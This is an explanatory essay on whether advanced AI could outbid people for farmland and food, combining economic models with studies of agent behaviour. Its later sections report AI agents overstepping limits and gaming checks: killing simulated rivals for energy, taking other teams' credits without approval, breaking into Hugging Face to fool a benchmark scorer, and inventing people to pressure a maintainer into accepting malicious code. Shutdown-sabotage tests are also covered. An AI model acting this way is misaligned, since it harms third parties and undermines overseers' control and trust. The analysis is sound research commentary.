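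Yudkowsky argues that European settlers in America did not always gain most by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because people's labour isn't necessarily worth more to a newcomer than the land they live on. Nor did horses survive the arrival of cars by specialising in the work where their disadvantage was smallest, since it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to live on. Europe has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890. Smith adds that hay had become cheaper. Horse numbers fell because stables took up city land and people had better uses for the time they spent looking after horses.

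These cases illustrate different dangers. Horses owned nothing and had only their work to offer, like a tenant with no savings. Native Americans held land, but governments often refused to uphold their claims or broke treaties that recognised them. A farmer who owns land has little reason to fear what happened to horses, but anyone whose title depends on a government that somebody else controls could lose their land as Native Americans did.

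### Wages that don't buy food

Most people own no farmland and buy food with their wages. Epoch AI's essay asks what would happen to wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

L is labour (including AI labour), K is capital (such as factories and roads), W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × Y/L. By the same reasoning, rent per hectare is c × Y/W.

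Adding AI workers faster than factories and roads pushes wages down, because each worker has less equipment. If the exponents on labour, capital and land are a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, ten times as much labour with no new capital would cut wages by about 60%. According to the essay, this would probably be temporary, if it happens at all, since AI workers could also build factories and invent better methods. In the long run the scarce input is land, or anything else that investment can't produce more of. If labour and capital both grow k-fold while land stays fixed, wages fall by a factor of k⁰·¹ and rents rise by a factor of k⁰·⁹.

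The next table applies these factors to the wheat field, for a worker who starts on $8,000 a year.

| Growth in labour and capital | Yearly wage | Rent per hectare | One person's wheat for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 | $600 | $63 |
| 10 times | $6,400 | $4,800 | $240 |
| 100 times | $5,000 | $38,000 | $1,600 |
| 1,000 times | $4,000 | $301,000 | $12,600 |

In the last row, wages only halve, but the wheat for one person costs three times the wage, because wheat fields have to earn the same rent as land used by machines. Wages fall below the price of that wheat once labour and capital have grown a little over 300-fold.

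The table applies Epoch AI's formula to food in a way the essay doesn't, and it assumes farmers keep using a hectare for every 6 tonnes. At $301,000 a hectare, they would instead stack greenhouses or make food from electricity, which could keep people fed while ending farming in its current form.

Better technology is the usual reason for optimism about wages. The essay notes that for thousands of years a growing population on limited land kept most people extremely poor, until innovation outpaced population growth after the Industrial Revolution. It argues that AGI could raise wages in the same way for many years, but that innovation must eventually slow down. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the formula, a rise in productivity (A) raises wages and rents by the same proportion,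 so a worker who couldn't afford to rent land before still couldn't, and higher wheat yields would help more than a rise in A.

Starvation used to set a floor under wages. If pay fell too low to live on, workers died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. The essay argues that AI workers would remove this floor, because employers could replace workers who died with machines whose only upkeep is energy. It describes a future in which AI systems push up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to eat.

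The essay guesses that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula gives no dates. These figures are personal judgements that also allow for laws protecting human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

People might lose access to tools as well as land. One argument on an economics-minded forum is that a superintelligence would outbid people for every machine because it would get more out of each one. If a tractor adds 20 tonnes to a human's harvest and 50 tonnes to an AI system's, the tractor's rental price can rise far above what the human could pay. Workers would earn only what they could with their bare hands, however many tractors the economy built. A commenter objects that people could form communities apart from the AI economy, as the Amish and Mennonites have. But those communities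 have land, and people who had already lost theirs would first have to find the money for some.

### The zone without AI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) formalises the idea that people could fall back on each other. It models an economy in which computing power can do any job, although some uses of it aren't worthwhile. A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing power their labour saves. If copying someone's labour takes 5 units of computing power, and each unit can produce $2,000 of output a year elsewhere, the wage is $10,000 a year. The wage stays at that level as computing power grows, so wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy without disappearing.

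Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Society would gain more from their work there than it lost by their leaving, which can't happen if markets already arrange production efficiently.

He acknowledges that this fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone has to compete for them. Suppose 20 tenant families want to live in the old way on 400 hectares. At the old rent they would pay $240,000 a year. If the rent rose to $5,000 a hectare, they would pay $2 million, an extra $88,000 a year per family. Such a zone protects people only if they own it or a government reserves it for them.

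Restrepo also answers this, arguing that if people own the land, their total income from wages and rents still goes up. In the wheat field example, a tenant with 20 hectares loses $8,000 a year in pay when the company arrives, while the landlord gains $88,000, so together they are $80,000 better off. The landlord could compensate the tenant with about a tenth of the gain, but nothing in the market makes the landlord do so. Restrepo calls distribution a central issue, and suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

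He lists feeding people as a possible example of "bottleneck" work, meaning work whose price would soar if the economy kept growing and the work did not expand. In his model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, so farming would be at least partly automated even in a future that goes well. Human farmers would carry on alongside the machines only where their labour was worth the computing power it saved.

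### Income from other sources

People would not necessarily starve as a result. Epoch AI's essay is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity instead of wages. In the last row of the table, the economy's output has grown about 500-fold. Sharing 1% of it equally would give five times the original output per worker, or about $67,000 each, enough to buy five years' wheat even at the inflated price.

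Investments would help people who own them. If the economy grows 500-fold and a person's shares grow with it, $1,000 becomes $500,000. Someone with no savings gets nothing from this growth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticising the view that everyone would lose out, acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own significant capital. It predicts extreme inequality among humans, but not that machines will hold all the wealth. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they generate goes to people. If they earn wages, competition between them could keep those wages near the cost of running them, and governments could tax the remainder at more than 50%.

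A forum reply to these notes says that people might struggle to hold a representative share of an economy while new technology was transforming it, and that property rights are less stable than people in rich countries tend to assume. Epoch AI's essay also says that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

Smith concedes that comparative advantage protects people only while something other than land and energy limits the amount of computing power. At present the limit is chip factories, which are extremely expensive and, by an industry rule of thumb, double in cost every four years. If energy alone could be turned into more computing power, it might become profitable to let people starve. Smith thinks most governments would then restrict AI's use of resources or tax its owners. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that it may be true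 that we wouldn't let everyone starve in the streets, but that this is a claim about politics and no longer an economic argument.

Smith seems to accept most of this in the introduction to his repost, where he says that AI taking too much of people's land and energy is a bigger economic danger than AI taking their jobs. If so, the two sides agree about the economics and differ mainly in how far they trust governments.

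### Whether governments would step in

Several researchers doubt that governments could or would act in time. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes one way they could fail. In his "production web", companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, and within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are a threat, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs.

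People die out at the end of Critch's story because machines ruin the resources people need while producing other things, not because anyone outbids them for farmland. Critch writes that "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" gradually become depleted or destroyed, and he gives arable land, drinking water and oxygen as examples. Christiano similarly expects fast-growing industry to wreck the human habitat. The later scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, in which solar panels earn more than crops, is a clearer case of outbidding. The difference matters for prevention, because owning a field doesn't protect a farmer if pollution kills the crop.

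Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who does what. In one version, some countries regulate loosely to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence. Governments that want to close the companies would have to fight a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve the goals of individual systems.

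A commenter questions whether an automated company that truly served its shareholders would act against their interests. Shareholders need to eat, so a company that understood this would not destroy the farmland they relied on. This objection is strong if a few owners control most of an industry, but weaker if thousands of companies each do a little damage, because each company's shareholders gain all the profit from its factory and suffer only a small part of the harm to the soil.

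Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments might stop protecting people from high land prices. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so even harsh rulers have had a reason to keep people fed and educated. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to do so. The people who most needed protection would then have the least influence over whether they got it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs such as food.

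They also describe how food could run out even if nobody bought up the farms. If people's spending becomes a tiny part of the economy, businesses may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people rely on. A farmer might own a field but find that nobody makes spare parts for the combine harvester or runs the local grain terminal. Growing wheat might still be profitable if those businesses existed, but they may have too few customers to survive.

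*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises this discussion as too abstract. It calls for concrete cases in which there would be strong incentives to harm people, such as by ending food production, and for some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. It also argues that a few governments and a small number of large AI companies could coordinate, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them of the danger, and that a slow decline would leave time to respond. The arithmetic above provides a little of this analysis of incentives, and suggests that the incentive to take land from food production could be very strong if people had no income, but fairly weak if they had even a modest share of the new wealth.

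Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline underestimate conflict. In these accounts, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the feared change arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which people's belief that the bank will fail makes it fail. He offers his historical comparisons as illustrations and doesn't claim that AI will follow any of them.

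Such a fight is likely to be about food, because people notice the price of bread doubling sooner than they notice their share of national income falling. Resistance could save the farms by forcing governments to set land aside. It could also make matters worse if the owners of the machines had robot police and didn't need the protesters' labour.

### Data centres and farmland today

People already choose between farming and computing whenever a company wants to build a data centre on agricultural land. A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt of electricity around the clock, at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, has a power bill of about $440 million a year. If the site covers 300 hectares, rent at $5,000 a hectare adds $1.5 million, or about a third of 1% of that bill. The company could pay ten times that rent with little effect on its plans, and no wheat farmer could match the offer.

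A one-gigawatt data centre would pose little threat to the world's food supply, even if its electricity came from solar panels on good soil. The panels would cover about 2,900 hectares, which could otherwise grow enough wheat to meet the calorie needs of about 70,000 people. A thousand such data centres would use a terawatt, more than a twentieth of all the energy humanity uses, and their panels would take up less than 0.2% of the world's cropland.

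If the data centre got rid of all its heat by evaporating water, it would need about 13 million cubic metres a year, enough to irrigate 2,600 hectares with half a metre of water. A thousand such data centres would need about 0.5% of the water that agriculture withdraws worldwide, but a single one in a dry valley could take the water that several dozen farms depend on. Companies can reduce their water use by cooling with air or reusing water, though this usually requires more electricity or equipment.

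At each of these sites, a landowner decides whether to sell, a company chooses between good soil and a desert, and officials decide whether to grant permission and supply water. Smith favours laws to keep AI from using too much of the land and energy people need, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. A rule that kept the wheat field in agricultural use would block the $5,000 bid even if the people who ate its wheat were too poor to match it, but it wouldn't stop an AI farmer from displacing the human tenant by offering $1,500.

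## What experiments and incidents show about existing systems

No existing AI system could take over the world's farmland, but researchers can observe how language models behave when they run short of something they need. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulation where agents need energy to survive.

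### Killing for energy

The agents move around a 30-by-30 grid. Staying still uses 1 unit of energy per step, moving uses 2, and reaching an energy source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt lists what agents can do, including giving energy to a neighbour and killing a neighbour to take its energy, but doesn't give them a goal.

To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still could roughly double its remaining time by killing the other. They repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." They don't say how many trials they ran, but their averages and standard deviations are consistent with six per model for each prompt, so the table assumes six when converting their percentages to counts.

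| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attack, "game" prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that certain models have genuine survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. The claim about size fits their results poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. As evidence of survival instincts, they cite GPT-4o, which attacked much less when the prompt mentioned a game. They infer that it had been treating the original situation as a real threat, but it could equally have been following cues in the wording. The comparison also rests on only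 12 trials. If mentioning a game made no difference and GPT-4o was going to attack in six of those trials anyway, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers told agents to collect some treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always headed for it. When told that the only route crossed lethal poison, four models obeyed in a third of trials, while three always obeyed. This is weak evidence about survival as an instrumental goal, because an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure either. The three models that always obeyed advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may well have died before reaching the treasure.

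Some studies make survival the goal from the start. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which produced 570 simulation logs, tells each agent that its "primary goal is to survive", so an agent that harms others is pursuing the goal it was given. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks a model to choose between obeying laws and ethics and preserving itself, and then to reveal its "true inner thoughts". A model could answer by continuing a familiar kind of story about AI, so its answer may not show what it would do with a real farm field.

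### Using up a shared stock

AI systems could also deprive people of food by using up a shared resource, as the automated companies do in Critch's production web. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) studies a simple version of this problem with GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest from a common resource. Each run places five copies of the same model in one of three scenarios. The best model had a survival rate below 54%, and all but the most powerful models failed to harvest sustainably. Communication between the agents was key to success.

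Overharvesting leaves the agents worse off, so it isn't good evidence that they gather resources to serve their goals. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that they may fail to predict the long-term consequences of their actions. One remedy it describes is to tell them before each harvest that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount.

Better planning might not be enough, though. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in later experiments by other researchers, stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by it. These results are more relevant to the market route, where many systems each do a little damage, than to a single system that has a use for a farmer's land.

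### Shortcuts in ordinary jobs

A more realistic test gives a model a routine job and leaves someone else's resources within reach. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing jobs that a company might assign to an assistant. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, a team was running out of cloud credits, and the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. This resembles taking a field on a small scale, because the credits are useful and someone else has a claim to them.

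Every model did each job three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software scored the runs from the resulting files and accounts, not from the models' output about their motives, although the researchers reclassified two runs by hand. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the counts for six of the conditions, some calculated from the published percentages.

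| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 17 times if it helped with the job and only once if it didn't. This is decent evidence that they took it because it was useful. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure increased the number of forbidden shortcuts ninefold. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making every permitted saving. It took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall,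 reported it and left the job unfinished.

When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models, the models took 13 shortcuts in 18 runs. Adding a policy reminder reduced the number to four, and so did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for power-seeking more generally, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. Seven models each did ten Linux administration tasks ten times under each of four conditions, making 2,800 runs in all. An AI judge flagged 51 runs, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of the total. Corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini often started later tasks without instructions after seeing their names in a queue, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some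 of its score to hallucination. For resource acquisition alone, the average score was under 1% and the highest was 3.7%, for GPT-5 mini.

As a control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore catch blatant cases, but the control doesn't show how many subtle ones it missed. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it had passed as harmless.

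Shutdown tests bear more on the threat route than on the taking route. In 2025, Palisade Research reported high rates of sabotage when it tried to shut models down during simple maths tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then reanalysed the tests. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the reanalysis indicates that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour. Results from Azarm and colleagues, who sent agents a coded security alert telling them to stop work, are also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, partly because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The model could have been cautious about impostors rather than trying to keep running. Threatening to terminate models with low scores didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks under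 the threat alone and 14 of 700 without it.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models worse

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might also teach the model to pursue whatever helps it get them. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published a paper on whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such instrumental goals, which included a set of 76 tasks called InstrumentalEval. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training.

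The researchers tested 16 saved versions of the model. The first had learned to imitate example answers, and the second had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other 14 came from a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Each version answered every task once, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

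| Stage of training | Tasks with such reasoning, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 12% |

This model's rate was lower after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. More than half of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. In preliminary results for a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end.

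To check whether the models were only reacting to harmful-sounding prompts, Alparslan and colleagues removed the pattern associated with such prompts from the scores. The difference between the first and last versions didn't change. The size of the peak is less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on about 69% of answers on average but only 55% at step 200, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

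The result doesn't rule out risks from reinforcement learning in general. The tasks cover behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying, but have no separate category for taking resources, and they measure what a model writes rather than what it does. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on checkable problems may create less pressure towards open-ended power-seeking than other kinds of reinforcement learning. Maths problems, for example, have an end point, and solving them doesn't require farmland.

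### The July 2026 incidents

In two incidents in July 2026, agents under test went much further and acted on real people's computers. In the first, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked.

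Each exercise required an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises, but they wrongly predicted that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They looked for private data at Hugging Face that might help them fool the scorer. In an earlier account from OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, the agents were instead trying to steal solutions. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that some agents looked for solutions, and others for credentials or shared infrastructure, but that the most common aim was to learn about the scorer.

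The agents gathered many resources, including login credentials, administrator access to a software store inside OpenAI, and the use of a computing environment that another company's customer had rented. METR describes these as serving the effort to cheat. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others looked for a possible connection between Hugging Face's computers and the exercises. When its helpers found none, it seemed to give up on the attack, although it may simply have run out of budget.

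Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. This does not fit well with the idea that each agent was maximising its own score. But many of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of a valid score, and METR found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents.

The second incident happened while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a hacking challenge with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

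AISI says the agent did this "to complete the task it had been set". Faulty prompts led some agents to believe there was no solution within the rules, but others broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It also can't say how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

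### Overreach or open-ended acquisition

In both investigations, the AI systems appear to have overreached while trying to complete a task they were set. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A reader of a post about the Hugging Face attack, cross-posted from the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it.

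This explanation describes instrumental goals quite well, although it is sometimes offered as an alternative to instrumental convergence. An agent that steals credentials to pass a hacking exercise is using them as a means to another goal. The incidents therefore support the first step of the argument about farmland, that resources serve a system's goal. They also support the third step on a small scale, because agents acted at other people's expense. According to METR, recognising that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assignment did not stop agents from joining it.

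They provide much less support for the second step, that the goal always has a use for more. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took 500. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass an exercise, and nothing suggests that they would have kept attacking companies after passing it. But none of these tasks rewarded an agent for taking extra, so they couldn't show much about how a system with an open-ended goal would behave.

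The survival simulation comes a little closer. In one version with two energy-rich areas, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and had reached the reproduction limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, but exploring uses energy, so this isn't the same as hoarding it. A better test would be to change the cloud-credit job so that every additional credit improved the agent's score, and then see whether the agent left any for the other teams.

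Overreach could still threaten a farm. Suppose a company tells a system to connect a new power supply by Friday, and the only approved site floods on Wednesday. A system that behaved like GLM-5.1 might put the equipment in a neighbour's wheat field. It would have no reason to take a second field, but the neighbour would still have lost the first, and thousands of systems with similar deadlines could each take one.

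### Early convergence or artefacts

Agents with different jobs used similar means, which is one reason to see the results as early signs of convergence. Hundreds of agents with different hacking exercises worked together on general-purpose cheats that would have helped nearly all of them. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* also suggests that models respond to whether a shortcut is useful. But the convergence thesis is about agents with very different *final* goals, and the agents at Hugging Face were all trying to pass the same scorer. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven jobs produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the thesis, and they found no direct evidence that models were planning coherently against their users.

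The argument that the results are artefacts of prompts and role-play is strongest for the survival simulations, where one sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, which found that models rarely schemed in realistic settings and that scheming was highly sensitive to prompts encouraging them to act as independent agents.

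The July incidents are harder to explain this way. Nobody asked the agents to break into Hugging Face or impersonate software contributors, and impossible exercises explain only part of what happened. Some of the AISI agents may have thought that the people they deceived were fictional, but real people are still at risk if a system can't reliably tell the difference.

Training rewards are a more plausible cause. If developers reward models for satisfying automated scorers, the models may learn to care about satisfying scorers, or at least to behave as if they did. The agents' fixation on how ExploitGym would mark them fits this explanation well, but it remains a guess because METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose during training. Even if the explanation is right, it offers little reassurance about farmland, since a system that seized land because training had rewarded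 it for hitting production targets would do the same damage as one that reasoned its way to that decision.

The two readings are therefore compatible. Training could produce the tendency, a prompt could set the task, and instrumental reasoning could connect the task to other people's resources. In practice, though, developers can fix a misleading prompt much more easily than a habit learned in training. Simple policy reminders worked with Gemini, which suggests that some of the behaviour is easy to correct. The July incidents are less encouraging, because the agents at Hugging Face already knew they were breaking the rules.

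### Far more capable systems

We can't tell from these results how often a far more capable system would take people's resources. Even for existing models, a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs, but a model that takes shortcuts in 1.8% of runs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. Over a million similar jobs, that model would take about 18,000 shortcuts.

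The models in these tests also had little to gain. None of them could seize a region, hold it against an army and use its land for decades, so their restraint doesn't show what they would do if they could. The paperclip maker described earlier, which spared a farm only until its yield rose, would pass any test with stakes this low.

Another limit is that Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 turns per task and ten tasks per run, which they say may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge. Acquiring resources often makes sense only over a long period, as with the field in the earlier example.

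A highly capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. In only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts did Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues find clear signs that a model suspected a test, but they can't tell how many models suspected one without saying so. The agents at Hugging Face already tried to falsify their own transcripts, though METR found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

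Greater ability could also make some of this behaviour less common. When the official procedure worked, the models in *Instrumental Choices* finished 98.9% of their jobs and seldom took a forbidden shortcut. A more capable system would get stuck less often on jobs like these, and so have less reason to break the rules. But people would probably give it harder jobs. Some agents at AISI also attacked real targets even though they already had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.
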